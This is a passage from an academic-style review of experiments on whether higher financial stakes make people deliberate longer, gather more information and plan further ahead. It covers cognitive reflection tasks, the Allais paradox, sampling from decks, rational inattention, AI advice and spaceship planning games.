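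The stopping rule makes it less surprising that a hundredfold rise in pay added only 72 seconds, because these problems resemble the testing example, where such a rise adds only a fixed number of steps. The stakes may also have risen much less than a hundredfold, since students probably cared about getting the answers right. If a right answer was worth $10 to a student for its own sake, the ordinary bonus added little to that, and her total stakes were only about 12 times as large with the high bonus as with the ordinary one. Enke and colleagues mention three other possible reasons for the small increase, which they cannot tell apart with their data: thinking may be very unpleasant, students may have been overconfident, or they may have believed that more thought would not help.

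### Missing effort or missing concepts?

Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these mistakes come from lacking "the right way of looking at the problem" and not from lack of effort. Camerer and Hogarth would call this a shortage of cognitive capital. On this account, high pay helped on the Cognitive Reflection Test because it is easy to show that the tempting answer is wrong. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball will notice the mistake. But someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result can spend another two minutes on the percentages without noticing that their answer is wrong.

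As evidence, they note that among people with the same pay, each extra minute went with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. At face value, this means the 72 extra seconds should have improved performance by little more than a point. But people who know how to solve a problem may finish quickly while those who are stuck take longer, which would make thinking longer look less useful than it is.

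The randomised comparison between the two bonuses avoids this difficulty. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, students took 56 seconds longer for the larger bonus and scored 10 points higher. That gain is roughly ten times what the correlation would predict, though some of it may have come from concentrating harder rather than taking longer. On the abstract base-rate problem, they took 142 seconds longer and did no better. Extra effort therefore improved answers on the task where checking is enough, but not on the one that needs a method. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation is.

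The two versions of the Wason task have identical logic, but averaged over all pay levels, 14% of answers were correct with the numbered cards and 57% with the bar customers. Telling the problem as a familiar story thus raised performance by 43 points, while the data rule out a gain of more than 3 points from the hundredfold bonus on the card version. Most students could evidently follow the reasoning once they saw what kind of problem it was.

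On a scale from 0 to 7, the students rated their confidence at 6.2 on average for the Cognitive Reflection Test and 5.3 for the base-rate problems, and these ratings hardly changed with pay. Enke and colleagues suggest that students working for the high bonus partly realised that their extra effort was not getting them closer to the answer. They also offer a simpler explanation, that students were sure they were right and saw little reason to go on. The second explanation fits the high ratings better. A person who follows the stopping rule but wrongly believes she has solved the problem will see no value in another step, however much money is at stake. If this explanation is right, telling people that their first answer was wrong might correct some of these mistakes, even without teaching them a new method.

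If missing concepts limit what effort can achieve, higher pay should help students with more know-how more than it helps others. Enke and colleagues tested this using university grades, income and scores on an intelligence test based on visual patterns, and found no robust differences in the effect of higher pay. This is weak evidence against their missing-concepts explanation, because splitting each task's sample by ability leaves fairly small groups, and general ability is only a rough guide to whether someone has met a similar problem before.

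They also take the anchoring result as evidence against a resource-rational model that Lieder and colleagues published in 2018. In this model, people use limited time sensibly and rely less on the anchor when accuracy pays more. But the result counts against the model only if students knew something that could have improved their estimates. Even a perfectly rational student would stop thinking if they had no idea how far away Jupiter is, because another minute of thought would help little.

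### Effort in pupils, minutes and lottery choices

Earlier experimenters, using smaller sums and other measures of effort, had also found that people worked harder for more money. Camerer and Hogarth report that in Kahneman and Peavler's memory experiment, people's pupils widened on average from 3.97 to 3.98 millimetres when they heard that a word was worth 1 cent, and from 3.99 to 4.04 millimetres when it was worth 5 cents.

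Pupil size can reveal effort in tasks that last only a few seconds, where response time has little room to vary. *Pupillometry*, a review marking fifty years of the method, describes it as a continuous measure of the intensity of mental activity that works whether or not people are aware of any change. But pupils also widen when people are excited, so in Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska's digit experiment, part of the reaction to a 5-cent trial may have been pleasure at the news. People's pupils widened more for the higher reward in the easier version of the task, where they only had to repeat what they had heard and extra effort could achieve little.

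Awasthi and Pratt measured effort as the minutes participants spent on problems that invite three well-known errors: the conjunction fallacy, trusting small samples too much, and continuing with a failing project because of money already spent. Paid participants spent over a third longer, close to the 39% increase in Nairobi, for a small fraction of the money. This conflicts with the Nairobi finding that an ordinary bonus did not change response times. The order of the Nairobi questions may have hidden an effect, or Awasthi and Pratt's participants may have cared less about the problems without pay, so that money could make more of a difference. The two experiments also differ on who benefits. Awasthi and Pratt's gains came only from participants who scored high on perceptual differentiation, as one would expect if effort helps only people with the right skills.

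*Lottery Choice* (Wilcox, 1993) uses decision time as a measure of the cost of deciding, in a simple model where people spend more time when the incentives justify it. Decision times changed with the incentives as the model predicted, but the choices themselves changed only when the lotteries were complex. Wilcox found that these changes could not be explained just by people becoming less erratic. He concluded that in complex experiments, the difference in pay between a good choice and a bad one may be too small to make careful thought worthwhile.

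"Complex" probably covers two kinds of difficulty, which may explain why this seems to contradict the Nairobi results, where high pay helped on the simplest problems and not on the difficult ones. Someone comparing complicated lotteries may know how to work out the chances but find it tedious, so more money gets her to do it. Someone facing the abstract Wason task has little to work out, but doesn't see which cards matter. Higher stakes should help much more with the first kind of difficulty than with the second.

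### Higher stakes and the Allais paradox

All the Nairobi problems had a correct answer. Many important decisions do not, and economists often judge those by whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, used the same laboratory to recruit 955 students for an online test of a famous inconsistency, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. It involves two choices between lotteries:

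| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | X for certain | 10% chance of 5X, 89% chance of X, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of X, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 5X, otherwise nothing |

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the higher total. If u(X) is the value she places on X and receiving nothing has a value of zero, she should take the certain payment in the first choice when u(X) > 0.89u(X) + 0.10u(5X), which simplifies to 0.11u(X) > 0.10u(5X). The condition for taking the safer option in the second choice is also 0.11u(X) > 0.10u(5X), so she should choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Many people instead take the certain payment in the first choice and the riskier option in the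 second.

Economists have often argued that such inconsistencies would disappear if people had enough at stake, but Allais expected the opposite. He set X at 100 million old francs, about $3.25 million today, because he thought certainty becomes especially attractive when the sums are large compared with a person's wealth.

In the experiment, X was either 100 Kenyan shillings (about 80 cents) or 10,000 shillings, which was the median participant's monthly income. Students playing for real money made only one of the two choices. If they had made both and been paid for one picked at random, the "certain" option would no longer have been certain. One choice per student can't show whether that student is consistent, so the researchers compared groups. If everyone followed expected utility theory, the share choosing the safer option should be the same for both choices. Other students made both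 choices for imaginary money.

| Stakes | Safer option, first choice | Safer option, second choice | Gap (percentage points) | Average time on first decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, low | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 | 155 |
| Real, high | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 | 184 |
| Imaginary, low | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 | 153 |
| Imaginary, high | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 | 176 |

Raising the real money at stake a hundredfold made students deliberate 19% longer on average. It also widened the gap between the two choices to more than double, so students departed further from the theory.

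Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Gneezy and colleagues point out that random mistakes push the share choosing each option towards 50%. At high stakes, mistakes would pull the 56.0% down and the 31.8% up, so the true gap would be larger than the observed one. There is similar evidence on a related pattern, the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference when the chances of winning in both options shrink by the same proportion. Some economists have argued that random errors could produce this effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, apply a stricter test, which they prove is unbiased under standard models of random choice, and still find the effect highly prevalent in existing data.

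The increase with stakes is less clear than the doubled gap suggests. At low stakes hardly anyone chose the safer option, so at most 14.8% of students could have shown the pattern that Allais described. At high stakes people became much more cautious in both choices, which left far more room for a gap. Measured in odds, the difference did not grow. The odds of choosing the safer option were about 3.2 times as high in the first choice as in the second at low stakes, and about 2.7 times as high at high stakes. More people departed from expected utility at high stakes, but part of the reason may be that more of them were so close to indifferent between the options that certainty could change their choice.

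Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, review 83 experiments and call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding" that is more likely to appear when payoffs are high and imaginary. The Kenyan students' imaginary choices fit that pattern, but raising the stakes widened the gap by about 14 points whether the money was imaginary or real. These results show no sign of the problem that *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* warned about, which is that imaginary money can distort how people respond to whatever else the experimenter varies.

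A departure from expected utility isn't necessarily a mistake. A student who could take home a month's income for certain may think carefully about a gamble with a 1% chance of leaving her with nothing, and turn it down because she would regret that outcome too much. Her choice violates the theory, but more thought might not change her mind.

### What response times say about search

A longer response time doesn't show what a person did with the extra time. She may have compared more possibilities, checked the same calculation three times or hesitated. The Nairobi times also include reading the question, and a student with $130 at stake might well read it twice. In a puzzle experiment by McGraw and McCullers, paid participants spent 289 seconds on a problem that unpaid participants solved in 181. The paid participants took longer because they were slower to see that the method they had been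 using no longer worked, not because they did more checking.

Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, estimated how close each participant was to being indifferent between two lotteries. People took significantly longer to decide when they were nearly indifferent, although they would then lose the least by choosing the wrong lottery. This complicates the high-stakes Allais results. Higher stakes made students more cautious, which brought many of them closer to indifference between the safe option and the risky one. Some of the extra 29 seconds may therefore have come from the difficulty of choosing and not from greater motivation.

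Students who imagined playing for 10,000 shillings took longer to decide than those playing for 100 real ones, with a median of 136 seconds against 118. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, cites Wilcox's experiment as showing that people think longer about real money than about imaginary rewards, but large sums may prompt people to take a question seriously even when they have nothing to gain.

The Nairobi tasks also can't show whether higher stakes make people search for more information, because everything participants could use was already on the screen or in their heads. The 39% increase is good evidence that very high stakes make people deliberate for longer, but it doesn't show whether they considered more ways of solving the problem. The lack of improvement on the abstract tasks suggests that few found a better one.

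The Wason task is the closest to a test of search, since it asks people which information they would look up. The correct answer is to turn over only the two cards that could prove the friend wrong. Students working for a month's income spent 52 seconds longer on the abstract version than those working for $1.30, but they were no better at choosing the cards and no less likely to make the usual mistakes, such as turning over the 8 and the green card.

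## Do people gather more information before choosing?

Participants in the Wason task say which cards they would turn over, but they never see the other side. In the sampling task, people do turn cards over, and the computer records each one. They see two decks on a screen and don't know at first what either pays. One might pay 3 points on every card, and the other 4 points on 80% of its cards and nothing on the rest. Each click shows a random card from one deck, and the card then goes back into the deck. People can draw as many cards as they like from either deck, and these draws cost nothing and earn nothing. When ready, they choose one deck for a single draw that pays real money.

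The number of cards someone looks at directly measures how much they search, and looking at more cards helps them judge the decks. Suppose one deck pays 32 points on 10% of its cards and nothing on the rest, while the other always pays 3. The risky deck is worth slightly more on average (3.2 points). But someone who draws five cards from it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing the 32, which would make the deck look worthless. After 16 cards, the chance falls to 19%. The only drawbacks of drawing more cards are the time it takes and the boredom.

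### Ten times the stakes

Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave students at the University of Basel six pairs of decks like these. In their low-stakes study, 44 students earned about 4 US cents per point, so a 3-point draw earned about 12 cents. In their high-stakes study, 39 students earned ten times as much per point. Another 40 students, also at the high rate, had to draw exactly 100 cards for each pair, which shows what a very thorough search would achieve.

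| | Low stakes | High stakes | High stakes, 100 draws required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of cards drawn | 11 | 33 | 100 |
| Trials in which the rare outcome never appeared | 50.3% | 25% | 10% |
| Median gap between observed and true frequency (percentage points) | 10.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Chose the deck with the higher average payoff (mean of six pairs) | 36% | 44% | 51% |

When the pay was ten times higher, students looked at three times as many cards and were half as likely to miss the rare outcome. The share who chose the risky deck when it paid 32 points on 10% of its cards also rose from 15% to 36%, close to the 40% among students who had to draw 100 cards. The threefold rise in search is close to the square-root growth that the stopping rule predicts for offers, though two pay levels are too few to show how search grows with pay.

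This is stronger evidence on search than the Nairobi response times, because each draw brought new information. But the two pay levels come from separate studies, so pay was not randomised, and the studies differed in other ways too. After each pair of decks, the high-stakes students had to report which outcomes they had seen and how often. From the second pair onwards they knew these questions were coming, which gave them another reason to draw more cards. The significance test also treated every trial as an independent observation, although each student contributed up to six, so it makes the difference look more certain than it is.

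In 36 of the 264 low-stakes trials, the student ignored one or both decks, and Hau and colleagues left these trials out of their analysis. They attribute the students' behaviour to the low pay. Including these trials would probably have lowered the low-stakes median and widened the difference between low and high stakes.

The extra search was worth very little money, because the better deck in each pair paid at most 0.2 points more on average, or 8 cents at the high rate. Students couldn't have known this in advance, since a deck might have contained a rare card worth $13 or more. Someone who follows the stopping rule has to decide how much to search based on what she might find, and may learn only afterwards that the decks were nearly equal.

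### Losses, practice and variability

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled raw data from 55 data sets in which 2,643 people could draw from two decks as often as they liked before choosing. Whether people earned money for their choices had no significant effect on how many draws they took. The median was 20 draws across both decks, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never came up.

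This result addresses a different question from the Basel result, although the two seem to conflict. Wulff and colleagues compared experiments that paid people for their choices with experiments that did not, and the two groups of experiments also differed in many other ways. They did not test whether larger payments led to more draws. Of the studies they list on what influences the amount of sampling, only Hau and colleagues' changed the incentives. The evidence that higher stakes increase sampling therefore comes from a comparison of 83 students.

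The possibility of losses had a clearer effect. Wulff and colleagues found that people drew about 1.6 to 1.8 more cards when they could lose points. *How choice ecology influences search in decisions from experience* (Lejarraga, Hertwig and Gonzalez, 2012) examined 15 cases where the same people faced both a pair of decks with gains and a matching pair with losses of the same size. On average, they sampled 25% more for the losses. In separate data from 80 people the difference was 29%, though 30% of the participants searched more for gains. The financial stakes were the same, because choosing the worse deck cost the same amount in either pair. People may search more because a loss matters more to them than an equal gain, or because the threat of a loss makes them more alert.

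People searched less with practice, and the average number of draws fell from 25.5 to 9.1 over 30 problems, a change almost as large as the one in Basel. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that people learned how the problems worked. In this dataset, one deck always paid a fixed amount and the other paid either more or less than that. Someone who knows this needs only a few cards to work out which deck is which. Boredom could produce the same decline, and we can't separate the two explanations from the number of draws alone.

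Seeing varied outcomes does not seem to make people search longer overall. When people had seen two different outcomes from the risky deck, they did draw 3.7 more cards from it than from the safe one, compared with 0.5 more when they had seen only one outcome. But people who draw more cards are also more likely to come across a second outcome. Mehlhorn, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2013), in *Observed Variability and Values Matter*, reanalysed the same data to find out which came first. Among trials with at least eight draws, those in which both outcomes had appeared by the eighth card ended after a median of 14 draws, compared with 16 for those in which only one had appeared. People who had seen both outcomes may have concluded that there was nothing more to see. Wulff and colleagues also found no effect of the payoffs' variability on the number of draws.

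Some influences in Wulff and colleagues' list look at least as strong as a tenfold rise in pay. In one experiment, people typically drew 18 cards when alone and only 1 when competing with someone else. In two others, fearful participants drew 45 cards, while happy ones drew 28 in one and 6 in the other. Fear matters for interpreting incentive studies because people with a lot of money at stake may search more because they are worried, not because they have calculated that it is worthwhile.

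Small samples also make decisions look easier than they are. In Wulff and colleagues' data, the average payoffs people saw from the two decks typically differed by about 40%. In experiments where people read a description of the decks instead, the true averages differed by 19%. Someone who has drawn a few cards is therefore likely to see a clear winner and stop. People who had missed an outcome chose the deck that had done better so far 89% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had seen every outcome. Like the Nairobi students who felt sure of their wrong answers, they may have seen no reason to continue.

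### Paying closer attention

In the sampling task, people have to click to get information, but economists have also studied how closely people look at information already in front of them. Theories of rational inattention apply the cost-benefit rule to attention. Dean and Neligh tested this idea in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (a 2018 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023). They showed participants 100 red and blue balls on a screen. Either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and participants had to choose the action that matched the number. There was no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting, and a few people did. Everyone had to stay until the last person finished, so nobody could leave early by hurrying.

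In the main test of incentives, 52 people answered 50 questions at each of four rewards. A correct answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to the chance of winning $40. Only one of the 200 questions, picked at random, counted toward payment, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. Paying in chances rather than cash has the advantage that, under expected utility theory, twice the chance of a prize is worth exactly twice as much to a person, whereas twice the money may not be.

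Accuracy rose from 67% with a reward of 5 points to 71% at 40, about 72% at 70 and 75% at 95. The difference between the lowest and highest rewards was highly significant, but making the reward 19 times as large reduced mistakes by only about a quarter.

The most widely used version of the theory predicts a much stronger response. It measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced, and assumes that the cost of attention is proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Suppose a person starts with even odds and pays enough attention to be right with probability A. If a correct answer is worth x and each unit of uncertainty costs κ to remove, she chooses A to maximise

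xA − κ[ln 2 + A ln A + (1−A) ln(1−A)].

The best choice satisfies

ln(A/(1−A)) = x/κ.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of being right, so doubling the reward should square the odds. For a reward of 5 points, participants were right 67% of the time, or odds of about 2 to 1. For 40 points, eight times the reward, the odds should have been about 2⁸, or 256 to 1, but they were about 2.4 to 1.

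These averages exaggerate the model's failure because they mix very different people. Some participants did little better than guessing at any reward, others were almost always right even for 5 points, and a third group became more accurate as the reward rose. But the model also predicted individuals' accuracy poorly. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same person. Accuracy at the higher reward was significantly lower than the model predicted in 66 of them and significantly higher in 8. Dean's *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (2022) compares only the lowest and highest rewards and reports that accuracy rose more slowly with the reward than predicted for 44% of people and more quickly for 19%.

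People's other motives may explain part of the shortfall, since they would have made total stakes rise less than 19-fold. The assumption about how much effort attention takes may also be wrong. Telling 49 balls from 51 with near certainty requires careful counting, which probably takes far more effort than forming the rough impression that is enough to be right 67% of the time. Dean and Neligh found that models in which the effort of attention rises more steeply fitted their data better.

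One experiment made information more valuable without changing what the existing options paid. In it, 28 people chose between a certain 50 points and a gamble that paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls, but only 30 or 40 if there were 49. Studying the balls could gain them at most 5 points. When there were 51 red balls, so that the gamble was the better option, they took it only 28% of the time. In another set of questions, the same people had a third option that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51, which made studying the balls much more valuable. They then took the original gamble 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls, but only 7% of the time when there were 49.

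This result is hard to explain unless people looked more carefully. If they had looked equally carefully in both cases, a new option could have drawn choices away from the gamble but could not have made it more popular. Dean and Neligh recorded only choices, so they can't say whether people counted more balls or just looked for longer. Everyone knows how to count, which may be why a few cents improved accuracy here while a month's income did not help with the abstract problems in Nairobi.

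### When people ask for less advice

Higher stakes can also make people turn down information. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked Americans six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always answer "I don't know". The researchers randomly decided who could consult an AI system and who had money at stake. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that the AI system almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would usually produce a wrong answer.

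Three experiments used this design, with between 812 and 853 people in each. People in the first experiment got an explanation of the payments once, at the start. People in the other two got it again with every question, and in the last experiment the advice appeared automatically. The table shows each result without stakes and then with them.

| | Requests for advice, out of six | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
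|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Payments repeated | 5.27 → 4.53 | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Payments repeated, advice automatic | not applicable | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes reduced requests for advice by 9% in one experiment and 14% in the other. Their effect on "I don't know" answers was less consistent. Stakes increased these answers significantly when the payments appeared with every question, except among people without AI in the last experiment. When the researchers explained the payments only once, neither increase was significant. Access to AI affected these answers far more than money did. With 10 cents at stake and frequent reminders, people answered "I don't know" 41% of the time without access to AI and 8% of the time with it.

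Penalties for wrong answers may lead people to say "I don't know" more often without making them think any harder. With no money at stake, a person loses nothing by guessing. But when a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, answering pays only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong.

The fall in requests is more surprising. Getting the advice took only a click, and anyone who distrusted it could have ignored it, so under the stopping rule higher stakes should not have reduced requests. Perhaps people feared that a fluent answer would sway them, or preferred to rely on their own memory. They may also have looked for the answer elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people used other sources, so total search may even have risen.

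The advice was so bad that asking for it less often wasn't a worse way to search. Asking less often also can't fully explain why people with AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake, because the share of correct answers still doubled from 7% to 14% when the advice appeared automatically. In that experiment, people without AI did no better with money at stake, so the money probably helped mainly by making people more willing to overrule the advice. The experiments compared no money with 10 cents a question, so we can't tell from them what people would do with much more at stake.

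### Shopping for a mortgage

Outside the laboratory, many people search very little even when the stakes are high. FloorDaily's *Most Potential Homebuyers Don't Shop Around for Mortgages* (2025) reports that nearly seven in ten mortgage shoppers in an analysis by the property company Zillow submitted only one application, although failing to compare lenders can cost tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a loan. National Mortgage Professional's *A Third Of Homebuyers Don't 'Shop Around' For A Mortgage* describes an earlier survey by the mortgage company Fannie Mae, in which 36% of people who bought a home in 2021 had received just one quote. The two figures may differ partly because a buyer can compare several quotes and then apply to only one lender. We can't tell from either figure how stakes affect search, because we don't know how many lenders the same people would have approached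 for a much smaller loan. Comparing people with large and small loans wouldn't answer this either, since they also differ in income, experience and how easily they can get credit. Among buyers with only one quote, 39% told Fannie Mae that they felt most comfortable with that lender, and 29% that they were satisfied with the quote. Some borrowers may also not realise how much rates vary between lenders, and so see little point in getting a second quote, however large the loan.

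## Do people plan further ahead?

Planning a journey or an attack in chess involves a series of choices, unlike picking a mortgage quote, and the value of the first step depends on the later ones. Planning depth is the number of future steps a person considers before acting. The number of possible sequences multiplies with each extra step, so nobody can consider them all in a long plan.

The cost-benefit stopping rule predicts that people will plan further ahead when more money depends on the plan, when planning takes less effort, or when the structure of the problem makes planning more useful. Most experiments have varied the effort or the structure. Few have varied the stakes, which is the only direct test of whether larger rewards make people plan more.

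### The best way to plan a route

In Callaway and colleagues' route-planning task, each click reveals the reward at one location. A click stands for one thought about a possible future, and the point deducted for it stands for the effort of thinking. In a later version, participants guide a cartoon spider along one of eight routes through a web of 16 locations. The rewards are still gains or losses of 5 or 10 points, but participants wait three seconds for each click instead of losing a point.

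Because the experimenters know the odds, they can calculate how much a click is worth. At the start, every location is worth 0 on average. Suppose a participant uncovers one location next to the spider. Half the time she sees a gain of 5 or 10 points and can send the spider there. Otherwise she sees a loss and sends the spider another way, where she can expect 0. The click therefore improves her result by (5 + 10)/4 = 3.75 points on average. If clicks cost more than 3.75 points, the best policy is never to click.

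After the first click, the calculation has to take account of everything she has seen. Write b for the current state of the map, including which locations she has uncovered, and λ for the price of a click. If she stops, she takes the route that looks best. Its expected value, V(b), is the sum of the rewards she has seen along it plus the average reward for each location still covered. If she clicks, she pays λ and faces the same decision again with a new map, b′. The most she can expect from here on is

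W(b) = the larger of V(b) and the best available value of E[W(b′)] − λ,

where E stands for the average over what the click might reveal. A computer can solve this by starting from maps with everything uncovered and working backwards, although there are over four billion possible maps. The solution gives the best place to click and the best time to stop in every situation. It is resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited thinking once the cost of thinking is counted.

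Callaway and colleagues compared this policy with the clicks of 95 people, who each planned 25 routes and earned a cent for every two points. On average, participants scored 0.92 points per route less than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than they would have scored by clicking at random. The 0.92-point shortfall excludes any loss from making too few clicks, which was a common mistake in the earlier version. Like the best policy, participants mostly explored whichever route looked best so far and tended to stop once one route was well ahead of the others, though they responded less strongly to the size of the lead.

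In further experiments, the researchers changed where large rewards could appear. When they could appear only at the first location on each path, people compared the first locations before looking further. When they could appear only at the end, people followed paths to the end, and if the rules let them click anywhere, they often started there and worked backwards. People departed most clearly from the model when all locations had the same range of rewards. They preferred to uncover locations in the order the spider would visit them, and did so for 92.4% of clicks, compared with 75.5% under the best policy, though this lowered their performance only slightly.

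All these experiments varied the structure of the problem and kept the pay per point and the wait per click the same. They show that people are good at choosing what to think about, but not whether people would think about more things if the pay were higher.

The fee for a click is also only part of the burden of planning. Felso's doctoral dissertation at the University of Tübingen added personal penalties to the model, including one for looking further into the future. With these penalties included, planning that looks poor can be the best policy for that person, and the model predicted people's behaviour better than simpler ones. But a researcher who infers someone's penalties from their clicks can explain almost any amount of planning afterwards, so a good test has to change the rewards or the fees and predict what that person will do next.

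### Raising the value of planning

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, randomly assigned 208 people to four versions of the spider task, and each person planned 35 routes. Two versions had a narrow range of rewards (−6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6 points), and two had a wide range (−1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 points). Within each range, one version deducted 1 point per click and the other deducted 5.

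The table includes the average gain from a first click, calculated the same way as the 3.75 points above. In the wide range, a covered location is worth −200 points on average. Someone who looks at one location and avoids it if it hides −1,000 can expect −40 instead, a gain of 160.

| Rewards | Price of a click | Average gain from a first click | Average number of clicks | Change over 35 routes |
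|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | Rose |
| Wide range | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | Rose |
| Narrow range | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | Fell |
| Narrow range | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | Fell |

People planned more when planning was worth more. With the narrow range, a first click was worth less than 5 points, and people hardly clicked when that was the price. They clicked about four times as often when the price was 1 point. With the wide range, even the higher price was tiny compared with the benefit, and the price made no significant difference to how often people clicked.

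The value of a first click was 80 times as high in the wide range, but people clicked only about nine times as often when clicks cost 5 points and about twice as often when they cost 1. This smaller response is to be expected in a small maze, where a few clicks are enough to find a good route.

He et al. left out 15 people who never clicked. Not clicking is right for someone who would lose 5 points for a click worth 2. If most of the 15 were in the group that lost 5 points per click, that group's true average was even lower than 0.64.

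The experiment comes close to a test of stakes, because points were worth money. At 0.2 cents per point, hitting a −1,000 cost $2, while the largest reward in the narrow range was worth just over a cent. But widening the range also changed the spread of outcomes. The narrow rewards were balanced around zero, whereas in the wide range one location in five hid a loss ten times as large as the biggest gain. People may have clicked more because they feared that loss, just as people in the sampling task drew more cards when they could lose points. The rewards listed by He and colleagues include no gain of 1,000 to match the loss. If the experiment did include one, a first click was worth about 190 points, and fear of losing is a less likely explanation.

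A cleaner test would multiply every narrow reward by the same number and keep the price of a click fixed. Paying more cents per point would raise both the rewards and the price of a click, because both are in points. The best number of clicks would then stay the same, unless people also disliked the effort of clicking.

People clicked more and more with the wide range and less and less with the narrow one, which suggests that they didn't work out the right amount of planning in advance. He and colleagues fitted several models of learning to the clicks. The results favoured a model in which people adjust their way of planning directly after seeing how well it worked, without first estimating what each possible click is worth. In this model, people also get an internal reward whenever a click reveals a better route than the one they had in mind. If this is how people learn how much to plan,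 they may plan too little for a rare, important decision, because they get no practice at it. The students in Nairobi had no such practice either, since they answered only two questions for the high bonus.

### Planning or habit

People can also act out of habit instead of planning. A commuter who takes her usual road home is relying on habit, but if she hears that a bridge has closed, she can picture the roads and work out another way. Researchers call this kind of planning model-based control, because the person uses a mental model of the world to simulate the consequences of each action. They call habit model-free control, which means repeating whatever has worked before. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, explain that habit is quick and easy but adapts slowly, because a person has to relearn the value of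 each action whenever circumstances change.

Many experimenters use a game called the two-step task to distinguish planning from habit. A player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There she chooses one of two aliens, who may give her treasure, and each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly during the game. Suppose she takes the blue ship, lands on the planet it visits less often, and gets treasure. A player who relies on habit will take the blue ship again because it led to treasure, while one who plans will switch to the other ship because it is more likely to return her to that planet.

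Most people do some of each. Researchers summarise the mixture with a weight, w, that runs from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. The player values each action at

w × (its value according to planning) + (1 − w) × (its value according to habit),

and the researchers find the w that best fits her choices.

The original game is a flawed test of incentives because planning doesn't raise earnings. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players with different mixes of planning and habit and found that the planners earned no more than the habitual players. Among 197 real players, the correlation between planning and earnings was only 0.10 and not significant. One reason is that a win or loss on a single visit is weak evidence of an alien's true chance of paying, so planners have poor information to plan with.

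The researchers therefore designed a new version. Each round starts with one of two pairs of ships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. The number of points on each planet changes over time. After finding many points on a planet, a player who plans knows which ship to take from either pair, while a player who relies on habit has to learn this separately for each pair. In this version, planning correlated with earnings at 0.55 among 184 players.

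In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) used both games to test the effect of stakes. At the start of each round, players learned whether it would pay the normal amount or five times as much. They planned more in the high-stakes rounds of the new game, but not in those of the original game, where planning brought no advantage.

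This is the most direct evidence in this area that higher stakes increase planning, because the rounds differed only in how much they paid. The comparison between the games is also evidence against the simpler explanation that people automatically try harder whenever they see a large number. Players seem to have sensed, probably from experience, whether planning was worth the effort. However, the games also differ in that the original has uncertain flights and pays all or nothing, which may make it harder to plan well even for players who want to.

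*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol of decision making*, a later study, also found that players planned more when the stakes were high. The evidence was overwhelming when the ships' destinations stayed the same, and weaker but still strong when the destinations kept changing and players had to keep relearning them. Players also planned less overall when the destinations kept changing.

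Two features of these experiments limit what we can conclude about larger rewards in general. First, each player saw both levels of pay, so she could save her effort for the valuable rounds without planning more overall, as Kahneman and Peavler's participants could when they learned words worth 1 or 5 cents. Second, the weight w measures how much a player relies on planning, not how far ahead she looks. Planning in the new game always means thinking one flight ahead, so nobody could have planned further ahead for more money.

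### Making planning harder

If people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, they should also plan less when planning is harder. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this by adding a step to the spaceship game. In simple rounds, players chose among three ships, each of which flew to a different planet. In complex rounds, they first chose a space station, which determined the two ships they could choose from next. The planets and their rewards were the same in both, so the researchers varied the effort of planning without changing the stakes.

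| Experiment | Time limit per choice | Did planning increase earnings? | Weight on planning, simple rounds | Weight on planning, start of complex rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | Yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | Yes | 0.82 | 0.69 |
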